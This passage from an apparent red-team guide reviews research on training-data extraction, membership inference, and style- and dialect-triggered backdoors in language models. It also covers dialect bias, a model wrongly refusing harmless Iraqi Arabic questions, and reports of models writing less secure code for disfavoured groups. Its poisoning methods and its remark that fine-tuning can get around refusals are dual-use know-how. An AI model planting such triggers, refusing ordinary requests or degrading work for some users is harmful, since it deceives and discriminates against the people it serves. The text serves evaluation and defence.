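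That figure counts a word as recovered if it falls within a five-word match in any of the outputs. Cooper objects that five words are far too few, and that the summaries supply names, events and short phrases from the text. He also says the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. One of their control experiments supports him. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o still "recovered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest exact passage was 18 words.

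Liu and colleagues also break down their results by match length, which allows a stricter count. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of at least 50 words, or roughly 2.7% of a typical book. The leak was much larger for a few books, and matches of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, some over 460 words, are genuine extraction.

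Llama 3.1 405B offers the most useful comparison for a red team because Meta published it both before and after instruction tuning. On the five-word measure, coverage reached 92% for the base model, which reproduced exact passages of up to 2,680 words. Coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning, then rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after Liu's team fine-tuned the model again. The percentages are inflated, but coincidence can't explain a passage of 2,680 words. Instruction tuning seems to have hidden the text without removing it, so an attacker who can fine-tune a model may be able to get around its refusals.

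### Leaks from post-training data

Those books were in the pretraining data, while the bank's transcripts would enter in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that post-training data leaks too. They gave models with public weights only the marker that opens a user's turn and had the models generate the user's message. This marker usually first appears in post-training, so prompting with it tends to produce text from that stage.

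Barbero and colleagues collected a million outputs from OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match to each among the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples. One output repeated a training question about arithmetic but changed some of the multiple-choice options. A character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while a comparison of embeddings gave 0.99. They estimate that character matching undercounts the leak at least tenfold.

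A different model reproduced some of its reinforcement-learning questions word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach a model to repeat the questions. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored 78% on a school mathematics test and 50% on an instruction-following test, while a model trained on the original data scored 74% and 66%.

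Comparing embeddings makes sense if the worry is that a competitor will copy a valuable dataset. It suits privacy less well, since two bank transcripts can mean nearly the same thing and contain different account numbers. Barbero and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.95 by inspecting examples. They didn't check how often outputs come that close to similar questions the model had never seen, so some of their matches may be questions that a good model would write anyway. The attack also needs control over the markers around a message, which users of closed services don't normally have, and the researchers didn't test any closed models.

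### Planting records that exist nowhere else

A canary is a unique record that testers plant in the training data so they can recognise it if the model outputs it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* traces the method to 2019. The bank could invent 400 customers, each with a random six-digit code, and add 100 of them to the transcripts once, 100 four times, 100 sixteen times and 100 sixty-four times. After training, testers would prompt the assistant with the words before each code and count how many codes it reproduced. A random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so even one correct code would be strong evidence of memorisation.

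Testers who can see the model's probabilities can also find weaker traces of memorisation. They rank all million possible codes by the probability the model assigns them after the same words. Without memorisation, the planted code would land in the top ten only once in 100,000 tries.

Canaries have to be added to the data before training, so an outside team can't use them on a finished model. The effect of repetition varies so much between training runs that a reassuring count from one run may not hold after the bank retrains. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* reports that word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily predict what plain questions will reveal. Testers should therefore ask the model for the invented customers' details as well as prompt it to complete their records.

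### Why average accuracy misleads

Membership in the training data can be sensitive even if nothing else leaks. If a bank trained an assistant only on conversations with customers in debt, knowing that someone's conversation was in the training data would reveal the debt. A typical attack compares how well the model predicts a record with how well a similar model that wasn't trained on that record predicts it. An unusually good prediction suggests that the record was in the training data.

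Consider two invented attacks, each tested on 10,000 members (people whose records were in the training data) and 10,000 non-members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members it flags (true-positive rate) | 60% | 2% |
| Non-members it flags (false-positive rate) | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| Share of flagged people who are members, in the test | 60% | 99.5% |
| The same share, if there are 10,000 members among a million people | 1.5% | 67% |

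Attack A has the higher average accuracy, but in a realistic population it flags about 402,000 people and is wrong about nearly all of them. Attack B's average accuracy is barely above chance, but it correctly identifies 200 members, and most of the people it flags are members. Testers should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many non-members. With only 1,000, a single mistake gives a rate of 0.1%. In the test that Cooper and colleagues propose, N unseen passages can support a rate no lower than 1/(N + 1), or about 0.02% for 5,000 passages.

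### When members and non-members differ in date

Records that were certainly not in the training data are often hard to find. For a model trained on the web, the easy choice is text published after the developer stopped collecting data. But that text is all newer than the training data, so an attack can succeed by telling old text from new.

Suppose the members are news articles from 2022 and the non-members are articles from 2025, and 70% of the newer articles mention a person, product or event that didn't exist in 2022. A rule that labels an article a member unless it contains such a mention would catch all the members and wrongly flag 30% of the non-members. Its average accuracy would be 85% without querying the model. Scoring at a low false-positive rate doesn't fix this, because a rule that flagged only articles looking ahead to 2023 would wrongly flag almost no non-members.

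Testers can check for the problem by training a classifier on the texts alone. If it can separate members from non-members, a membership attack's score on the same texts is weak evidence of a leak. It is better to hold back a random sample of records before training, so that members and non-members come from the same source and period. The bank could easily do this with its transcripts, but outsiders testing a commercial model usually can't.

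The Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues has a version of this weakness, because its training passages date from 2021 to 2023 and its unseen passages from 2024. If new names make the later passages harder to predict, the comparison exaggerates memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort. New names alone seem unlikely to explain the difference between 0.74% and 0.04% for 50-token passages, but they could account for part of it.

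### Automating an inversion test

Few organisations could repeat all these tests by hand for every model. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built software for routine testing, although it tests image classifiers, not language models. It reconstructs images from a classifier, then uses vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, to interpret them. It calculates four scores:

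- quality loss, or how often a separate classifier assigns the reconstructions to the right class
- feature loss, or how often software infers the right class from a written description of the reconstruction
- label loss, or how often a vision-language model picks the right class from the image
- model stealing loss, or how accurately a copy fine-tuned on the reconstructions classifies the original training images

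The software averages the four scores and rates the risk as low if the result is below 55%, high if it is above 65%, and medium in between. In tests with ten classes of everyday images, the VGG16 classifier scored 69.0% under one attack, MobileNetV2 64.3% and ResNet50 55.9%. Under a different attack, which took up to 48 hours, VGG16 scored at most 60.7%, so the same design can be high-risk or medium-risk depending on the attack.

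A test on five classes of military vehicles shows another problem with the average. The classifier's quality loss was 100%, but the other scores were between 15% and 26%, so the average was 41%, which counts as low risk. Shumaker and colleagues explain that the attack keeps only images that the target classifies correctly, which raises the quality score. This resembles the flaw that Ho and colleagues found in evaluator classifiers.

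The scores also measure what an attacker can learn about whole classes, for example that the classifier recognises tanks. They don't compare reconstructions with individual training photographs, so a low score doesn't show that those photographs are safe. If the bank automated its own tests, reporting canary and membership results separately after each retraining would be better than averaging them into one number.

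### What a failed extraction attempt shows

If n independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, that limit is about 0.1%, so an attacker who made 100,000 attempts could still expect up to about 100 successes. The limit applies only to the procedure that the testers used.

The amount of text recovered from a model depends on the procedure. GPT-4.1 refused to continue the Harry Potter novel after the first chapter, so the researchers recovered only 4% of it. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more text from the same model, which showed that it had retained more of the novel than the first procedure recovered.

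A model can also memorise text that is practically impossible to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author and found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the earlier book. Only 12.3% of that book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. They used different thresholds for different books, and at the highest, a passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract. Such a passage is safe from an attacker who can only sample from the model, but a better prompt or fine-tuning could change that.

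A failed attempt to extract private data is more informative if the same procedure has recovered text that the model is known to have memorised. If testers recover nearly all the codes that the bank planted 64 times but no real customer's details, they have good evidence that those details are harder to extract from the assistant than the codes. If they recover none of the codes either, the attack may be too weak to find anything.

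## Can a dialect be made into a hidden trigger?

A planted code and many of the backdoor triggers described so far are easy to recognise because they are unique strings. A dialect consists of many features of grammar, spelling and vocabulary, most of which also appear in other people's writing, so a filter has no single odd word to search for.

The word-counting classifier for film reviews shows how weak signals can combine into a trigger. Suppose poisoned reviews raise the odds of ten common features to 1.5 each. None of these features would look suspicious, since many ordinary words have more extreme odds. But a review with all ten gets a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If it also contains "dull", with odds of 0.112, its score is 6.5 and its chance of being positive is 87%. With "dull" and only two of the features, the chance is 20%. The effect of a style trigger therefore depends on how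 much of the style a message contains, unlike a secret phrase, which is either present or absent.

### Bible verses and sentence patterns

The first style backdoors targeted classifiers. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used software to rewrite training sentences in styles such as Bible verse, Shakespeare or song lyrics, then gave them false labels. The paper reported attack success rates above 90% in almost all cases. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on five model architectures and three tasks. Its software paraphrased each sentence separately, so the poisoned examples shared almost no words that could reveal the attack.

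Grammar alone can also serve as a trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack called Hidden Killer, in which every poisoned sentence opens with a subordinate clause, as in "When the lights came up, the audience left."

But the high success rates for styles were misleading. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran the same test sentences through unpoisoned classifiers. The table shows how often BERT, a small language model that researchers often use for classification, gave the attacker's label.

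| Trigger | Task | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | Sentiment | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 points |
| Bible style | Hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 points |
| Sentence pattern | Sentiment | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Sentence pattern | Offensive language | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 points |
| Inserted words | Sentiment | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |

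The sentence pattern was a real backdoor, but most of the misclassifications caused by the Bible style also occurred without poisoning. Shen and colleagues found that rewriting sometimes changed a sentence's meaning, so that the attacker's label was correct, and sometimes produced text unlike anything in the training data. Tests of a dialect trigger also need to compare poisoned and clean models, because a model may treat the dialect's speakers worse even without poisoning.

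### Style triggers in chat models

Chat models can learn style triggers too, but less reliably than word triggers. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, fine-tuned four models to add a line promoting a website whenever a request was in a certain style. They poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually poison. A nonsense word used as the trigger worked in 91.5% to 99.5% of attempts. Informal English, the style closest to a dialect, worked in 59% to 69% of attempts on three of the models and 8% on the fourth, Llama-3.1. The rate rose to between 73% and 90.5% when the researchers also changed the training objective, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do.

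Styles also lack clear boundaries. When Wei and colleagues tested a backdoor triggered by legal language on customer-support tickets, Llama-3.1 added the promotion to 90% of the tickets in legal style and to 73.5% of the ordinary ones. A backdoor that misfires this often is easier to notice, but it also harms people the attacker didn't mean to target.

Filters miss styles, which gives the attacker an advantage. Wei and colleagues tried ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a text less predictable. It flagged 78.5% to 83% of the texts with the nonsense word and 1.5% to 3% of clean texts. For texts in one of the six chosen styles, the highest rate was 11%, for informal English. A stricter threshold might catch more texts poisoned this way, but it would probably also discard honest messages from people who write informally or in a dialect.

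A coding style, like a dialect, can be a trigger that users supply in their own writing, so the attacker doesn't need to alter their prompts. *Poison with Style* describes an attack that makes coding models give vulnerable code to programmers who write in a certain style.

### Pairing a dialect with stereotypes

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, directly tested one dialect, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), also called African American English. They chose ten stereotypes about African Americans and had GPT-4o write prompts in AAVE, each with a toxic answer that matched one of the stereotypes. They mixed these pairs into Dolly-15k, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and used the mixture to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

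The researchers then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language. Abbas and colleagues don't state the scale, but Detoxify's scores run from 0 to 1, so the figures below are probably averages multiplied by 100.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, standard | 3B, AAVE | 3B, standard |
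|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3,996 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 23.84 | 11.50 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.10 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

(The paper lists the clean counts of 3,996 and 3,800 the other way round, which doesn't fit its stated poison rates of 0.1% and 5%.)

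The last row has the clearest result. After training on 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the 1B model's toxicity score was 66.1 on AAVE prompts and 7.40 on standard English, up from 0.60 and 0.30 before poisoning. The model had learned to respond to the dialect, or to something that came with it. The effect wasn't limited to AAVE, since toxicity on standard English also rose, reaching 11.5 with 200 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset.

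### Are larger models more susceptible?

The table in Abbas and colleagues' paper doesn't support their conclusion that the larger model was more susceptible. The 1B and 3B models each had the higher AAVE score on three of the six poisoned datasets, and the 1B model had the higher average, 17.4 compared with 10.1.

The claim looks even weaker when the poisoned models are compared with their unpoisoned versions. Every poisoned version of the 1B model scored higher on AAVE than the unpoisoned one, while four of the six poisoned versions of the 3B model scored lower than the unpoisoned 3B model. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the 3B model's gap between the dialects was 0.6 points, down from 4.5 points without poisoning.

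The scores also don't rise steadily with the number of poisoned examples. In the larger dataset, the 3B model's AAVE score was 16.58 with 50 poisoned examples, 1.45 with 100 and 2.43 with 200. With 200 poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 3,800 to 15,000 nearly tripled the 1B model's score but cut the 3B model's from 35.07 to 2.43.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that complex interactions between model size, context length and how the trigger generalises may explain the pattern. Chance is a simpler explanation. They report no repeated training runs or error bars, and in other poisoning experiments results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. The test may also have been small. The paper's percentages from a separate evaluation of stereotypes are all even numbers, which would fit a test of 50 answers per model. If the toxicity test was the same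 size, a single very toxic answer could raise the average by as much as two points. That could explain the difference between 1.45 and 2.43, but not a score of 66.1.

Results for two other models, in the paper's appendix, make the basic effect more convincing. Mistral-7B's AAVE score was 0.99 with no poison and rose with every increase in poison within each dataset, reaching 14.53 in the smaller dataset and 19.95 in the larger. Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores barely changed until it received 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, when it scored 24.1 on AAVE and 1.9 on standard English. With that dataset, three of the four models had a large gap between the dialects, and the exception was neither the largest nor the smallest model.

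### What the model judge adds

A toxicity classifier can miss a politely worded stereotype, so Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o check each answer for the ten stereotypes and rate its bias from 1 to 5. The 3B model trained on the smaller dataset with 200 poisoned examples did worst, with stereotypes in 72% of its answers and an average bias rating of 3.6.

The judge's results for low doses are harder to interpret. It flagged stereotypes in 34% of Qwen's answers after training with four poisoned examples, and in 38% after training with 200 among 15,000 clean ones. For Mistral, the figures were 36% and 42%. The paper gives no rate for the unpoisoned versions of these two models, so the judge might have flagged a third of their answers anyway. The judge also saw the prompt and was asked how biased the answer was toward Black people, so the prompt's dialect could have affected its ratings.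 Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, point out that few researchers have studied how dialect affects such judges, and they built a test covering 60 language varieties to find out.

Abbas and colleagues also report that the poisoned models produced racial slurs in response to hostile prompts that the clean models refused, although the poison contained no slurs. They see this as a sign that the poison weakened the models' safeguards in general. That may be true, but they don't say how many prompts they tried, and fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

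The October 2025 revision is more cautious. Abbas and colleagues added a Southern dialect and reported that poisoning raised toxicity and stereotyping for both dialects, most consistently for AAVE. In the abstract, they changed their description of standard English from "comparatively unaffected" to lower-scoring but "not immune", and dropped the claim about larger models. The Southern dialect results suggest that the attack doesn't depend entirely on a model's existing prejudices about Black speakers.

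### A larger model, with half the data poisoned

One researcher ran an informal experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researcher used pairs of questions with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in AAVE, and collected ten answers to each. GPT-4o scored how well the answers matched the behaviour expected of a safe assistant. The original model got almost the same scores in both dialects, so any later gap would probably come from the training.

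The researcher then fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 medical questions, half in AAVE with harmful answers and half in standard English with sound ones. Afterwards, the model scored clearly lower on the AAVE version of every test question, including questions unrelated to medicine. The backdoor was imperfect, since three of the standard English questions also drew some harmful answers.

A related test suggests that a dialect can become a trigger by accident. The researcher tested a version of the model that other people had trained on bad medical advice in standard English only. On all but a few questions, it behaved better when the question was in AAVE. Its bad behaviour seemed to depend partly on the question being in the same dialect as its training data.

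The experiment used only a handful of test questions and one family of models. Ten answers to the same question are also better evidence about that question than about the dialect as a whole. The experiment does show that a 14-billion-parameter model can learn a dialect trigger when half of its fine-tuning data teaches the distinction, but it does not establish how little poisoned data would be enough.

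### When the attacker builds the model

Poisoning half the data is unrealistic for an outsider who slips examples into someone else's dataset, but easy for someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of attacker, who can poison up to the whole dataset. They tried to make Llama-2-7B speak negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

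Researchers have compared triggers based on form, which are particular words in the prompt, with triggers based on meaning, which cover any question about a topic however the user phrases it. A dialect falls between the two because it is a matter of form but, like a topic, has no fixed wording.

Another model rated the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. When the goal was a negative bias, attacks triggered by particular words averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. The most effective attack triggered by meaning averaged 0.37 in its basic form and 0.48 in a variant, and Das and colleagues conclude that meaning-based triggers generally work better for negative bias. But GPT-4 had written the training answers for that attack, and a similar attack that used Llama's own answers averaged only 0.21. The quality of the poisoned training answers may therefore matter more than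 the kind of trigger.

That weaker attack worked much better with more poisoned data: its score for OpenAI rose from 0.15 when 5% of the data was poisoned to 0.58 when all of it was. Positive bias barely worked with any share of poisoned data, perhaps because the model already spoke favourably about these topics. Most of the backdoored models scored nearly as well as the original on a standard knowledge test.

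### Triggers that involve a change of language

A switch between languages is similar to a dialect trigger but easier to notice. The developers of the Gaperon models planted harmless triggers during pretraining so that others could study them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines one of these triggers, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French.

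Software trained to identify languages still classified the model's internal state as English through most of the network's middle and later layers. A defence that searched those layers for signs of French would therefore miss the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) cautions that other kinds of backdoor may work differently inside a model.

In Gaperon, the trigger is a fixed phrase and only the response involves a change of language. Code-switching, the mixing of two languages in one message, can also be the trigger. In experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, some code-switching patterns worked almost every time. Many bilingual people write like this every day, so this trigger, like a dialect, would single out a group of users.

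### Would it work at a realistic scale?

Both dialect experiments planted the trigger by fine-tuning a finished assistant, and neither trained the model further afterwards. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Neither experiment tried planting a dialect trigger in pretraining data, so it is unclear whether one would survive the whole process of building a commercial assistant.

The finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in pretraining probably doesn't apply to dialects, because the trigger was a rare string and dialects are common on the web. If a corpus contained a million ordinary documents in AAVE, 250 poisoned ones would make up only about 0.025% of the examples from which the model learned to continue AAVE text.

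Fine-tuning data can be very different. Abbas and colleagues added AAVE prompts with toxic answers but no AAVE prompts with harmless ones. Their 200 poisoned examples were 1.3% of the larger dataset but may have been nearly all of its AAVE. The poisoned share of the AAVE examples therefore probably matters more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset. If so, a simple precaution for the bank might be to include plenty of good answers to customers who write in AAVE in its training data, though neither experiment tested this.

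### Does machine-written dialect stand in for real speakers?

In both experiments, language models wrote the AAVE used for training, so the trigger may have been features of machine-written text rather than the dialect. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a backdoor triggered by subtle differences between machine-written and natural text. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* describes another that uses rewriting by a language model.

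Wei and colleagues had a ChatGPT model reword the requests without asking for any particular style, and tested the rewording as a trigger. With ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, three of the four models partly learned this trigger. Phi-4, for example, produced the planted line for 54% of the reworded requests and 16% of the originals.

This could have affected the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, since GPT-4o wrote all the poisoned prompts while people wrote the Dolly dataset. They don't say who or what translated the test prompts into standard English. If a machine did, both versions were machine-written, so machine writing alone wouldn't explain a gap as large as 66.1 against 7.40. The Qwen experiment is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because different models rewrote the training and test questions, but both models came from OpenAI and may write in similar ways.

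Even without such traces, a model's version of AAVE may be a poor imitation. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, describe AAVE as a rule-governed dialect with more than 30 million speakers. They found that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred to continue in standard English even when the preceding text was in the dialect. Such a model may produce standard sentences with a few informal spellings. One of the Qwen test questions included "somethin'" and "a whole lotta effort", which speakers of many kinds of English might write. Only its last clause, "how I make a quick buck", used grammar more typical of AAVE.

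A backdoor trained on machine-written AAVE might react to informal spelling and ignore the grammar. It could then miss many AAVE speakers and affect other people who type casually. Researchers could check this by testing the trained model on messages from real AAVE speakers and on casual messages in standard English. Neither experiment's write-up includes this test. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn a trigger spread across a whole style of writing, but weaker evidence that the trigger would pick out people who speak the dialect.

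## How can testers tell whether dialect alone changes a model's behaviour?

A model that nobody has poisoned may still treat speakers of a dialect differently. To check, testers can send it the same request in two dialects and keep everything else fixed. The method comes from the matched-guise test in sociolinguistics, which *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces to 1960. In that test, participants hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about each speaker, so any difference in their answers comes from the accent.

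*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) adapted the test to language models. The researchers showed models short texts in AAVE or Standard American English and asked about the writers. In one version, each standard text was a translation of an AAVE text. In the other, the texts also differed in meaning, which is closer to real life but can't separate the effects of dialect and topic. The models associated AAVE with traits such as "lazy", matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. The same models described African Americans more favourably when the prompt named a race. The models tested are now several generations old.

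### Replications on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. A negative gap in this table means the models rated AAVE texts lower.

| Judgement | Average gap | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
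| Hireability | −0.305 | 14 of 19 |
| Intelligence | −0.179 | 11 of 19 |
| Anger | +0.153 | 9 of 19 |
| Self-discipline | −0.148 | 9 of 19 |

The largest gap is the easiest to explain without dialect bias, since a model might rate any casual writing as unprofessional. According to the paper, though, nothing in AAVE's grammar justifies a lower rating. A third set of texts in casual standard English would help show whether the model is reacting to dialect or to casualness. The gaps in hireability and intelligence are smaller but more worrying.

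Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. They ran each rating five times and took the majority. Their measure of effect size was

d = (average difference within pairs) / (standard deviation of those differences)

For "articulate", the effect size (d) was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.6 would mean that the standard version got the higher rating in about 73% of pairs. For "determined", d was below 0.2 in every model, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no significant difference. When the models saw both tweets side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by 52% on average, but other Llama models did not show a consistent increase.

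Kondapally and colleagues also averaged the absolute differences between ratings and found a gap above zero for every trait. That result means little by itself, because absolute differences can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce a positive average. Testers who use this measure need to rate the same tweet twice to see how large a gap random variation produces.

Dialect bias also occurs outside English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias in nearly all the models it tested, and in a word-association task the larger model was more biased in 18 of 20 significant comparisons.

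These studies mostly measure how a model rates a writer when asked to, and those ratings may not predict how it answers that writer's questions. In the small Qwen experiment described earlier, the original model's answers were about equally safe in both dialects.

### Refusals and answer quality

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared dialect with stated identity. They asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B often gave evasive replies. The table shows how many it gave in four of the six conditions, each with about 2,200 prompts.

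| Signal in the prompt | Evasive replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| Instruction in AAVE | 116 | 5.3% |
| Plain English, no identity stated | 95 | 4.3% |
| Instruction in Singaporean English | 16 | 0.7% |

Haq and Saldías compare dialect prompts with prompts that stated an identity, and conclude that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around refusals. Compared with plain English, however, the AAVE instruction drew slightly more evasions, and the difference of 21 could easily be chance. The Singaporean English instruction drew fewer, and that drop is too large to put down to chance, but its wording may simply have made the task clearer. Many of the evasions were requests for the full prompt, and only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit policy refusals.

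Every AAVE prompt also began with the same sentence, so the experiment tested one AAVE sentence about 2,200 times. The comparison between stated identities is better controlled because only one word changed. Saying "Black" raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with saying "White".

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 models on questions written by native speakers of Iraqi Arabic. Claude Fable 5 refused seven questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, such as those for "now" and "good", and Anthropic's interface labelled them as prohibited "cyber" content. The refusals recurred in three separate runs. The other 26 models refused no questions, and Claude Fable 5 refused none in standard Arabic.

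The refusals were wrong, but the test doesn't fully isolate dialect as the cause. It had 50 comprehension questions in Iraqi Arabic and only 20 in standard Arabic, and the questions weren't matched pairs. Asking the same questions about the equivalent standard words would be a better control.

Poor matching matters even more for the paper's claim that most models score 14 to 18 points lower in Iraqi Arabic. The Iraqi score includes a difficult task, extracting details from official letters, that has no equivalent in the standard Arabic score. GPT-6 Astra averaged 84.4 across the three Iraqi tasks but scored 53.7 on the letters, so it must have averaged about 99.8 on the other two, and its apparent dialect gap comes almost entirely from the letters.

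### Prompts designed to bring out bias

In *Red-Teaming for Uncovering Societal Bias in Large Language Models*, Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they agreed with 1,154 statements that combined social groups with stereotypes. To provoke biased answers, they tried a direct instruction to give harmful answers, a request to imagine an upsetting situation, and a list of stereotypes presented as trusted knowledge. The table shows the percentage of biased answers when the models also had to explain their answers.

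| Model | No attack | Direct instruction | Upsetting situation | List of stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.4 | 22.6 | 63.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.4 | 7.9 | 26.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.8 | 68.1 | 43.1 | 70.4 |

No single attack worked best on every model, so a team that tried only one could badly misjudge the risk. The format also mattered, as GPT-4o's 27.9% result fell to zero when it didn't have to explain its answers. The list of stereotypes is also an odd test of inherited bias, because a model that agrees with it may only be following an instruction to trust the text it was given.

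Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, tested models including LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that gender bias was easier to elicit than racial or religious bias, and that larger models were often more susceptible.

### Does naming a group make generated code less secure?

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. The US security firm tried each task without added context and with 120 different descriptions of who the code was for, running each version five times. Without added context, 19% of the code was vulnerable, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

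That comparison changes both the kind of system and the place. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report that gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group named. If the figures come from the same runs, only 4.4 points of the increase are due to mentioning Tibet. With 250 responses per description, that is 68 flawed programs against 57, a difference that could easily be chance. The 42.1% rate for control systems run by the Islamic State is much harder to attribute to chance.

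CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several other groups, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong. But with 120 comparisons against the baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the post doesn't mention a correction for this.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried four approaches to replicating CrowdStrike's finding and saw no noticeable effect. The first used 100 responses per condition, which would detect a rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. They also found flaws in 85% of the code generated without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding.

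Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports a similar test of five newer models. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, asked each model to write an administration console, first with no client named and then for a US government agency. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, stayed level for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test had some good controls, including harmless clients such as a football fan club and versions of politically sensitive tasks that replaced China with Russia. But the models refused so often that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. If a model refuses different tasks for different clients, the remaining code isn't directly comparable.

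The four Chinese developers did not respond to questions from Fox News. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told the outlet that the prompts were unnatural and that the evidence didn't support the stronger causal claims. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. He suspected that the behaviour was a side effect of training the models to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and CrowdStrike gives a similar explanation. Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the company also sells AI evaluation services.

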